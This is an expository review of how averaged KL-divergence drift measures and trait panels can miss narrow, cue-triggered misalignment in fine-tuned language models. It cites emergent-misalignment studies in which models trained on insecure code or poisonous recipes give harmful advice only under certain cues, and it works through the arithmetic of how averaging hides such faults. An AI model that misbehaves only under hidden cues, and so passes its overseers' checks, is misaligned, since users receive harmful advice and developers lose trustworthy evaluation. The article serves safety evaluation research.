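# Why averaged drift measures miss narrow changes in a fine-tuned model's behaviour

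## How drift is measured and how averaging dilutes a narrow change

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a skill, a style or a set of rules. The model produces every reply with the same weights, so training it for one task can alter its behaviour on others. Developers look for these side effects partly with drift measures, which quantify how far the fine-tuned model's outputs or internal activations have moved from the original model's. Drift measures usually average over many prompts and many words of output, so they can miss a change that affects only a few of them.

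Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced such a change on purpose. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. Four fifths were ordinary recipes without fish, and the rest were fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient. Earlier research had found that training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave harmfully on all sorts of topics, which is called emergent misalignment, and had tested for it with eight open-ended questions. Dubiński and colleagues asked variants of these questions in a plain form and in a form with a fish or sea theme, and sampled 100 answers to each. The model gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about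 historical guests for a seafood dinner party. On TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the fine-tuned model did as well as the original.

A tester who asked only the plain questions would have approved this model, because it misbehaves only when the prompt contains a certain feature, called a cue (or a trigger, if somebody planted it deliberately). Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. It is one form of narrow shift, a change in behaviour that affects only a small class of prompts or only a few positions within a reply.

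### Trait panels and their backstop

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens already written, $y_{<t}$, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution, $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$. The software draws one token from it and appends it to the text, and the model computes the next distribution. Standard fine-tuning takes pairs of prompts and desired replies and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise the average of a loss that Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write as

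$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The loss falls as the model gives each token of the desired reply a higher probability. It covers only the training examples and has no term that penalises changes in the model's behaviour on other prompts, so someone has to check whether that behaviour changed.

A trait panel checks for drift directly, using a fixed set of tests that each score one named trait. Kaplan (2026) built one in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. It has 30 questions on self-interest (does the model turn down resources or powers that its task does not need?), 30 on whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Each question in the first two sets comes in six paraphrases. A separate language model labels every answer as aligned or not, and the result is the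 difference in percentage points between the rates of aligned answers from the two models being compared.

A panel gives results that are easy to understand, such as "12 points less often aligned on self-interest", but somebody had to think of testing self-interest first. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) write in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, a comparison of automatic methods for finding what changed between two models, that fixed evaluations "can only detect what they were designed to measure". In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) add that many tests reduce a reply to a single token such as "Yes" or "No", and two models can agree on that token but differ in how they hedge, justify or elaborate.

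A drift measure compares the probabilities a model assigns to text before and after tuning, without testing for a particular trait. In principle, any change in what the model tends to write will therefore move it, including changes nobody anticipated. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, define drift as a divergence between the original and the tuned model, averaged over general prompts, and limit how much of it fine-tuning may cause. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, records the side effects of each choice as a divergence on held-out reference prompts, the prompts on which a drift measure is computed. A low value is worth taking seriously because *TMS* (2026) proves that this kind of divergence limits how far any score between 0 and 1 can move on average, for prompts from the same distribution as the ones measured.

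### Divergence between two models

The usual ingredient of a drift measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the expected value of $\log(P/Q)$ when outcomes are drawn from $P$. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is finite only if $Q$ gives some probability to every outcome that $P$ can produce, and *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) includes this condition in its definition. For example, if $P$ gives a token a probability very close to 1 and $Q$ gives it about 1 in 55, the divergence is about 4 nats.

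Applied to two models' next-token distributions at one position, after the same preceding text, this gives the per-token divergence. The step from there to a whole reply is short. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio for the reply is a sum of log-ratios for the tokens. Take the average over replies that $P$ writes, group the replies that share the same opening, and each term becomes the per-token divergence at its position:

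$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \right].$$

This is the chain rule. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives it step by step for texts of fixed length, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states it for replies of varying length $T$, such as a chatbot's.

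Nobody can compute the left-hand side exactly, because a model can write infinitely many replies. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) describe the common workaround, which is to sample replies from $P$ and average their log-ratios. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true value cannot. They improve on it by using the right-hand side of the chain rule. At every position of a sampled reply, they compute the divergence between the two next-token distributions exactly, over the full vocabulary, and then add up the results. They prove that this estimate is never noisier than the simple one.

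Many drift figures are sums over all the tokens in a response. Others divide that sum by the number of tokens, $T$, to get a per-token mean. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), which compares reasoning models with the models they came from, defines its divergence over whole responses and reports values from single digits to hundreds. A total of 300 nats over a 3,000-token response would be a mean of 0.1 nats per token. Readers need the response length to convert between the two.

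Some researchers prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two, $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba uses Jensen–Shannon divergence in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a token-by-token study of models trained by reinforcement learning, for three reasons. The measure is symmetric. It stays defined when one model gives a token zero probability, which happens whenever the software cuts off the unlikely end of the distribution. And it never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an aggregate. That cap is also a drawback when looking for a narrow shift, because the shift may appear only in a few extreme positions. The measure also doesn't obey the chain rule, since per-token values can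 add up to far more than $\log 2$ over a long reply, while the divergence between the two distributions over whole replies cannot exceed $\log 2$.

### Which model comes first, and who wrote the text

KL divergence depends on which model comes first. In an invented example, the original model opens its reply to some request with a refusal 99.9% of the time and with "Sure" 0.1% of the time, and after fine-tuning each opening occurs half the time. The divergence is 2.76 nats with the new model first. It is only 0.69 nats with the original first, because the large log-ratio for "Sure" is then weighted by only 0.001. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.21 nats in either order. KL divergence is sensitive to behaviour that was rare in the original when the new model comes first, and to behaviour that the new model has dropped when the original comes first.

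Published work uses both orders. Yuan and colleagues put the original model first, so that every tuned model is compared with the same starting point, and *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* puts the new model first. The choice may hardly matter over most of a reply. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that when two models are close, training with either order changes a model in the same way, to a first approximation. The orders give different results where the models disagree strongly. A narrow shift consists of such places, so a low figure in one order is weak evidence that the figure in the other is low.

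The text on which the models are compared is a separate choice. At each position both models receive the same preceding tokens, which may come from the original model, the new one or a third party. Zucchet and Linderman stress that a per-token measure doesn't specify which text to use, whereas a divergence over whole replies does. The chain rule holds only if the model named first in the divergence wrote the text. Per-token divergences on any other text are still valid, but their sum is no longer the divergence between the two models' replies.

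Qi and colleagues used both methods, for different purposes. To compare safety-trained models with their counterparts that lacked safety training, they used a fixed set of harmful answers written by a third model. They found that the divergence was concentrated in the first few tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment. To track a model as fine-tuning undid its safety training, they had the fine-tuned model write its own replies to harmful requests and measured the divergence on those replies.

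Which model writes the reply also matters for the fish recipes. If the original GPT-4o answers the fishing-trip question, the reply will be sensible, and the fine-tuned model's tendency to give bad advice can show only at positions where it might have departed from that reply. If the fine-tuned model answers, some replies will turn to bad advice, and the comparison will also cover the text after that point. On the plain questions, the choice of writer would make much less difference because neither model is likely to stop giving a sensible answer.

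### The dilution formula

Take $N$ prompts with replies of $T$ tokens each. Fine-tuning usually moves every distribution a little, so let each position carry a background divergence of $b$ nats. Now add a narrow shift: in a share $w$ of the prompts, $k$ of the $T$ positions carry a further $d$ nats. The background contributes $NTb$ in total and the shift contributes $wN \cdot k \cdot d$. Dividing by the number of positions, $NT$, gives

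$$\text{mean divergence} = b + w \, \frac{k}{T} \, d.$$

The second term is the narrow shift's contribution, which is its size $d$ multiplied by the share of prompts it affects and by the share of each reply it occupies. Dilution here means the reduction caused by these two fractions.

In an invented example, a narrow change adds 4 nats of drift to each of 5 tokens in a 300-token reply, on 1% of prompts, against a background of 0.01 nats per token. This adds $0.01 \times (5/300) \times 4 \approx 0.00067$ to the mean, which rises from 0.0100 to 0.0107. A developer would have little reason for alarm, because a harmless run with a slightly higher learning rate could plausibly give the same figure, and only a comparison run on clean data would show what the background should have been. Yet on the affected prompts the per-token mean is about 0.077, nearly eight times the background, and the opening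 of the reply may be entirely different.

Summing over the reply instead of averaging removes the factor $1/T$, so the shift adds $wkd = 0.2$ nats to the average divergence of a reply, however long the reply is. The factor $w$ stays because the sums are still averaged over prompts. But the background also grows with length, to $300 \times 0.01 = 3$ nats, so the shift is still 6.7% of the background, the same ratio as 0.00067 to 0.01. Summing makes the shift easier to detect only if the background is close to zero at most positions or its size is known well enough to subtract.

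Real replies differ in length, and fine-tuning can change the length greatly. Kempf and colleagues found that replies averaged 68.1 tokens for a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and 495.8 for the original model. Five shifted tokens are 7% of the shorter reply and 1% of the longer one. The mean also depends on whether every reply or every token gets equal weight. If every token does, a short reply that has gone wrong counts for less than a long one that has not.

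The same arithmetic applies to averaged trait scores. If the aligned rate falls by $s$ points on a share $w$ of the questions, the overall rate falls by $ws$ points. For example, if a test set of 100 questions includes one sea-themed question that draws misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, the overall aligned rate falls by less than a tenth of a point because of it.

Kaplan saw this dilution in a preliminary version of his panel, which covered seven traits. The overall score did not change after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, although self-interest alone had worsened by about 18 points. If the seven traits count equally and the other six do not change, an 18-point drop in one lowers the overall score by 2.6 points. The preliminary run was small, and the interval for the self-interest figure was roughly 7 to 30 points. A second run with new questions found a smaller but still clear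 drop of 12 points.

Averaging trait scores can also hide changes, because increases on some questions cancel decreases on others. KL divergence avoids this problem because it is never negative. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of one open model and 92 of another with their originals, category by category. In many categories, the spread between versions was larger than the average shift, so the average for a model family poorly predicts the shift in any one version.

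### Dilution and absence

Averaging can dilute a narrow change only if the sample includes prompts that the change affects. A statistic based on the largest values instead of the mean may then detect it. A different failure occurs when no reference prompt contains the cue, because the data then include no direct observation of the model's behaviour under that cue, and no summary statistic can supply one.

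How likely absence is depends on the frequency $q$ of the cue and the number $n$ of prompts drawn independently from the reference distribution. The chance that at least one prompt contains the cue is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If a cue occurs in 1 of 10,000 prompts, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 9.5% chance of containing it. In the roughly 90% of samples that don't contain the cue, it contributes exactly zero to the mean. A 95% chance of including the cue requires about 30,000 prompts, or roughly $3/q$ for a cue that occurs with frequency $q$.

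Even when one test prompt contains the cue, averaging dilutes its effect. With the numbers from the earlier example, one affected prompt among 1,000 adds 0.000067 nats to the mean, less than 1% of the background.

Tests that score finished replies are even more likely to miss a narrow change, since a cue may produce the bad behaviour only some of the time. Suppose the cue occurs in 1 of 10,000 prompts and, as with the fishing trip, 8.7% of replies to it are misaligned. With one reply per prompt, it takes roughly 344,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad reply. A drift measure has an advantage here because it uses the model's probabilities, which show the raised chance of a bad reply at the point where good and bad replies diverge, even if the sampled reply is good.

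Kempf and colleagues saw both failures on the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice on some of these prompts, and their methods detected it. But the difference appeared in only 3.4% of a held-out set of 500 prompts, so averaging over all the prompts would have shrunk it about thirtyfold.

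Their other case was a model that an earlier team had fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither of the two methods Kempf and colleagues compared detected this. In retrospect, they saw that few of the prompts gave the model a chance to reveal the assumption, and that its replies on the dataset never stated it. The methods instead detected a general loss of quality, with shorter and less detailed replies that sometimes broke off or repeated themselves. This loss would very likely have pushed a drift measure on those prompts above zero too, but the developers could not have learned about the assumption from that figure.

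## The case for average drift as a general check

Average drift is attractive as a general check mainly because it needs no list of traits. It also takes little compute, because once a reply exists, each model needs only one pass over it to give its next-token distributions at every position, and no separate model has to grade the answers. Many developers fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) note in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that these developers can switch the adapter off and run the same text again, which takes very little extra memory.

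There is a mathematical argument too. Because KL divergence is never negative, a low average leaves little room for large changes on many prompts.

### What a low average rules out

Let $D(x)$ be the KL divergence between the two models' whole replies to a prompt $x$, and let $\bar D$ be its mean over the reference prompts. Suppose that on a share $s$ of the prompts the divergence is at least $a$ nats. Those prompts alone contribute at least $s \cdot a$ to the mean, and the remaining prompts cannot subtract anything. So $s \cdot a \le \bar D$, or

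$$s \le \frac{\bar D}{a}.$$

Markov's inequality limits how many prompts can show large drift when the average is small. If the mean drift is 0.02 nats per reply, the model drifted by 1 nat or more on at most 2% of the reference prompts, and by 4 nats or more on at most 0.5%.

Pinsker's inequality turns the same mean into a limit on behaviour. Take any trait that a judge could read off a finished reply, such as "contains harmful advice". For a given prompt, let $p$ be the probability that a reply from one model has the trait and $q$ the probability for the other model. Sorting all possible replies into two bins, with and without the trait, throws information away and so cannot increase the divergence. Hence

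$$D(x) \;\ge\; p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\ge\; 2(p-q)^2.$$

To see the second step, hold $p$ fixed and look at the middle expression minus the right-hand one. The difference is zero when $q = p$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $(q-p)\left(\frac{1}{q(1-q)} - 4\right)$, and the second bracket is never negative because $q(1-q)$ is at most 1/4. The difference therefore falls until $q$ reaches $p$ and rises afterwards, so it never drops below zero. Rearranging gives $|p-q| \le \sqrt{D(x)/2}$ for each prompt. The average of several square roots is at most the square root of the average, so over all the reference prompts

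$$\text{mean of } |p-q| \;\le\; \sqrt{\bar D/2}.$$

When $\bar D = 0.02$, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the average rate of any trait can have changed by at most 10 percentage points.

A low average drift guarantees a limit on the average size of the change in every trait at once, regardless of direction. No trait panel offers this guarantee. It holds only for the true mean, though, and a sample that misses a rare cue can underestimate that mean.

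The bigger difficulty is that 0.02 nats is very little drift for a whole reply. A per-token mean of 0.01 nats also sounds small, but over 300 tokens it adds up to 3 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in a rate to $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$, or 122 percentage points, and Markov's inequality limits the share of prompts with changes of 1 nat or more to 300%. Both limits are above 100%, so neither rules anything out. For a 300-token reply to drift by only 0.02 nats, the per-token mean would have to be about 0.00007 nats.

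A divergence of 3 nats is enough for a drastic change in behaviour, so a sharper inequality would not restore the guarantee. Suppose the original model shows some trait in 5% of its replies, and the new model writes only replies with that trait, in the same relative proportions as before. The trait has then gone from 5% of replies to all of them, and the divergence, with the new model first, is $\log(1/0.05)$, or 3.0 nats.

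Even where the limits apply, they restrict how common a large change can be but hardly restrict how bad it is where it occurs. A mean of 0.02 nats is compatible with a divergence of 4 nats on 0.5% of the prompts, which is enough to raise a trait's frequency on those prompts from 2% of replies to all of them. For a cue that occurs in 1 of 10,000 prompts, the same mean permits a divergence of 200 nats whenever the cue is present.

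### Drift and forgotten skills

The guarantees rule nothing out at levels of drift that fine-tuning can easily reach, so the practical case rests on experiments. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether drift predicts forgetting, the loss of old skills while a model learns a new one. It compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the correct ones more likely.

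They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, using reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning with many settings for each. They also trained a robot-control model, OpenVLA 7B, to pick up a can. They measured the language model's forgetting on six public benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks: HellaSwag and Winogrande for common sense, MMLU for academic knowledge, IFEval for following instructions, HumanEval for programming, and TruthfulQA. They measured the robot model's forgetting by testing how well it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning left the scores on these old tasks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning that reached similar accuracy on the new task lowered them considerably, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

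Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. They settled on the KL divergence with the original model first, averaged over prompts from the new task. The choice of prompts matters because nobody can list all the old ones. Reinforcement learning on language models takes a lot of compute, so they tested this measure most thoroughly on a toy problem, ParityMNIST. A small network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many output distributions therefore solve the task perfectly, just as many replies can satisfy one request. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting as its loss of accuracy on those pictures.

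Across about 500 runs and intermediate checkpoints for each training method, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Runs of both methods lay on the same curve. With the new model as the first argument of the divergence, $R^2$ was 0.93. Total variation, the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any event, gave an $R^2$ of 0.80. Measures of activation change gave 0.52 to 0.55, and measures of weight change gave 0.34 to 0.58.

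This correlation could arise because harsher training raises both drift and forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues manipulated drift directly. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct answers closest to the original network's output, then used labels drawn from it for supervised fine-tuning. Networks trained this way forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence, at least in the toy setting, that forgetting depends more on drift than on the training method.

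Reinforcement learning drifts less than supervised fine-tuning because a right-or-wrong reward tends to move the model towards the closest distribution that is always correct, while the answers used in supervised fine-tuning may lie much further away. Closeness here is measured by KL divergence with the new model first. The closest distribution keeps the model's own correct answers in their existing proportions and discards the rest. Its divergence from the original is $-\log p(S)$, where $p(S)$ is the probability that the original answered correctly. The trait that went from 5% to 100% with a divergence of 3 nats changed in this way.

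For the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noisy estimates of divergence and accuracy, partly because the residuals average zero. But the residuals of an ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term always average zero, so a zero average doesn't rule out a second cause of forgetting. Lambert (2026) quotes the 0.96 figure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, without mentioning that it comes from the toy network.

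A separate group, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), found a looser relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. Reinforcement learning again caused a much smaller drop than supervised fine-tuning. When trained on the knowledge questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 38.5 points on the other tasks with supervised fine-tuning and none with reinforcement learning.

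Chen and colleagues publish KL values for 18 runs of the two smaller models, estimated on 100 examples each. The correlation between divergence and lost accuracy was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variance. In some pairs of runs, the one that drifted more lost less accuracy. The Qwen model drifted by 34.9 during reinforcement learning on Countdown and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. When it trained on its own correct answers to the knowledge questions, it drifted by 3.0 and lost 14.0 points.

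Much of the weakness comes from pooling the three tasks. The KL values range from 0.4 to 1,254.7, and Countdown produced by far the largest. Within each task, the published values give correlations of about 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for the other two. These figures are rough because there are only six runs per task and the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning accounts for much of the pattern. Still, they suggest that average drift is useful for comparing training runs on the same task, though a single threshold for all tasks looks unworkable.

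Both papers predict loss of skill, measured as accuracy on benchmarks, and a model can keep its accuracy while it picks up a bad disposition. For example, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on poisonous fish recipes, and it did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, one of the six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used to detect forgetting. The two safety benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study come closer to measuring character, but they enter the correlation only through an average with the other tasks, so predicting that average well doesn't mean predicting either safety score well.

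### A penalty on drift during training

Better evidence about character comes from Kaczér and colleagues, who tried to prevent emergent misalignment by holding drift down during fine-tuning. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0).$$

The first term is the usual loss. The second is the KL divergence between the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and the original, with weights $\theta_0$, calculated on the same training examples. The coefficient $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$ sets the strength of this drift penalty. The penalty discourages drift but does not cap it, so the model will still drift wherever doing so lowers the first term by more than it raises the penalty.

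Kaczér and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four sets of harmful examples. One contained code with hidden security holes, and the others contained subtly dangerous answers to innocent legal, medical and security questions. After training, they asked each model two sets of questions. The general set was the eight open-ended questions from the earlier research on emergent misalignment, each in three formats. The other set was 30 questions on the training topic that were not used in training. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers without the penalty and with $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.1$, the setting they chose after trying several.

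| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, penalty | Training topic, no penalty | Training topic, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

Broad misalignment fell by 90 to 92% on all four datasets, and the models gave far fewer incoherent answers. This strongly supports average drift as a general check, because the penalty contains no description of misalignment and applies only to the training examples, yet it improved behaviour on unrelated questions. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that drift on the new task predicts damage elsewhere.

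The type of drift seems to matter. Kaczér and colleagues also tried penalising the distance between the two models' internal activations, which had almost no effect. After the legal training, 26.8% of the general answers were misaligned, slightly more than with no penalty. They tried five strengths of this penalty and none worked, although a still stronger one might have. Activation distance was also a poor predictor in the toy network, so the evidence mainly supports measuring average drift in the outputs.

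The narrow harmful behaviour was much harder to remove. On questions from the training topic, the penalised models still gave 38% to 69% as many misaligned answers as the unpenalised ones. After the medical training, more than a third of the answers to medical questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the original model. The code figures are harder to interpret because a model trained on secure code also gave misaligned answers to 14.6% of the code questions. Every figure comes from a single training run, though the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct showed a similar pattern.

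Kaczér and colleagues count this as a failure of the penalty for the opposite reason. They wanted the narrow behaviour to survive intact, as a stand-in for any unusual task that a paying customer might legitimately want to teach a model, so for them the penalty suppresses too much. Someone who wants to use low drift as a sign of safety has to conclude from the same numbers that it suppresses too little.

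A stronger penalty largely removes the narrow fault. Misaligned answers to medical questions fell to 6.6% with the coefficient at 0.3, and to 0.8% at 1.0. But a weaker penalty can leave the fault almost unchanged. On the code dataset, the next setting below 0.1 cut misaligned answers to general questions from 4.0% to 0.5%, but 50.2% of answers on the training topic were still misaligned, almost as many as without any penalty. A tester who asked only the general questions would have found the model close to the original.

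Developers cannot simply choose a very strong penalty, because it can block useful learning as well as harmful learning. Kaczér and colleagues devised an algebra task in which operators swap meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models got between 30 and 38% correct on the three altered versions. With the penalty at 0.1, they stayed at 0 or 1%, where they had started. On the version with normal operators, the penalised model scored 48%, compared with 37% for the model fine-tuned without the penalty.

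The penalty did less harm on more realistic tasks. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalised model scored 44.6% and the ordinary fine-tuned one 41.6%. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without the penalty and to 87.7% with it. The harm seems to depend on how improbable the desired answers are under the original model. The penalty prevented learning entirely when plus had to mean something else, but did little or no harm when the model could build on what it already did.

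The protection may not last, either. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment became general again after a little further training without the penalty. Low rates on 24 general questions also don't rule out misalignment that appears only with cues from the training data.

The medical result also shows how little average drift a narrow fault requires. The original model gave misaligned answers to 0.23% of the medical questions and the penalised model to 35.77%. With the new model first, the two-bin inequality gives an average whole-reply divergence of at least 1.5 nats on such questions. If 1% of the reference prompts are medical questions of this kind and nothing else has changed, the fault has to add only 0.015 nats to the overall mean. The real addition would probably be larger, since fine-tuning also alters style and length, but a model with this fault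 could in principle stay within even the strict limit of 0.02 nats per reply. This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, which at that limit allows the average rate of misaligned answers to change by up to 10 points. A rise of 35.5 points on 1% of the prompts changes the average by about a third of a point.

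## The case against: misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts

The most detailed evidence of misbehaviour that general questions miss comes from Dubiński and colleagues. They studied three ways of suppressing emergent misalignment: mixing the harmful training examples with benign ones, training on benign examples afterwards, and rewording the training prompts so that the harmful behaviour looks acceptable. All three largely worked on the standard questions, but some of the misalignment came back when they added cues from the training data to the same questions.

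They scored answers and did not calculate any divergence between models, so their results count against averaged drift measures only when combined with the dilution formula. They also did not test drift penalties, so Kaczér and colleagues' penalised models may not react to cues in the same way.

### How a model learns to misbehave on cue

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on coding requests answered with code that contained security holes. The users had not asked for the holes, and the assistant did not mention them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on the same requests with secure code had no such effect.

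Context mattered even in these early models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts evoked a coding context. They suggest that training can lower the loss on harmful examples by making the model worse in general, or by making it worse only when the prompt has features that the harmful examples share, such as a code template. Benign examples discourage the general change much more than the conditional one, because a model that misbehaved everywhere would do badly on them, but they rarely contain the features that trigger conditional misbehaviour.

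The resulting shift affects only prompts that contain the cue, but on those prompts the model recommends harmful things and endorses extreme views on topics far from its training data. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that behaviour tied to a deliberately planted trigger could survive later safety training, but in most of the experiments below, nobody planted the cue.

### Harmful examples mixed with benign ones

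The poisonous fish recipes have the same form as the harmless recipes around them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. Misalignment on sea-themed questions rose with the share of poisonous recipes. The contrast described earlier between plain and sea-themed questions comes from GPT-4o trained on the 20% set.

That contrast is less clear in the full results. The main text reports no misaligned answers to plain questions at any of the three shares, but charts in the appendix show some for GPT-4.1 even at 10%, so a tester asking plain questions would have had some warning about that model. The rates for sea-themed questions are also rough. With 100 answers per question, the 1.4% for the seafood dinner party is one answer or perhaps two.

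A larger experiment used harmful and benign data that look nothing alike. Dubiński and colleagues mixed Betley and colleagues' insecure code with ordinary chat. The users' messages in the chat came from a public dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote the replies. They varied the share of code from 0 to 100% and trained at least three models at each share. They asked the models each of the eight standard questions 100 times, with and without a system prompt (an instruction the model receives before the user's message). The system prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, but didn't ask for anything harmful.

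With 20% code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the prompt, the rates on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% for every mixture up to 90% code, so 10% ordinary chat was enough to make the models look almost fully aligned. Ordinary chat had much less effect under the coding prompt, where reducing the share of code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate only from 25.0% to 22.3%. These are averages, and the rates varied widely between questions.

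Cues other than that exact prompt also raised misalignment. Embedding the question in code for a web application did so, as did a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, though to a lesser degree. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from a different company, showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which real users often make.

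Now suppose that a developer has a broad test set in which 1% of the prompts resemble the coding context. GPT-4o's 22.3% rate on those prompts adds

$$0.01 \times 22.3 \approx 0.22$$

percentage points to the overall rate of misaligned answers. If the model also misbehaves on 0.4% of the other prompts, the total is about 0.62%. Among 1,000 answers, the developer would find roughly six misaligned ones instead of four, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

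The contribution to average drift could be just as small. The untuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the coding prompt, so the two-bin inequality from the previous section, with the original model first, requires a divergence of at least $-\log(1-0.223) \approx 0.25$ nats per reply on such prompts. If they make up 1% of the reference prompts, they add 0.0025 nats to the mean, an eighth of the strict limit of 0.02 nats. This is a minimum, like the figure for the medical fault.

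A separate group, Mai and Kaczér (2026), reproduced part of this in *ContextLift* on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned it on 600 examples of bad advice mixed with 5,400 ordinary conversations, with three training runs for each topic. Their cue was one sentence about the user's situation, placed before a standard question. For example, a user mentions rotating the company's admin passwords and then asks how to make a quick buck. The table gives the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned.

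| Topic of the bad advice | No cue | With cue | Lowest and highest run, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 2.1 | 11.5 | 11.1 and 11.6 |
| Legal | 2.4 | 16.9 | 14.3 and 21.1 |
| Medical | 1.7 | 22.0 | 17.2 and 27.0 |

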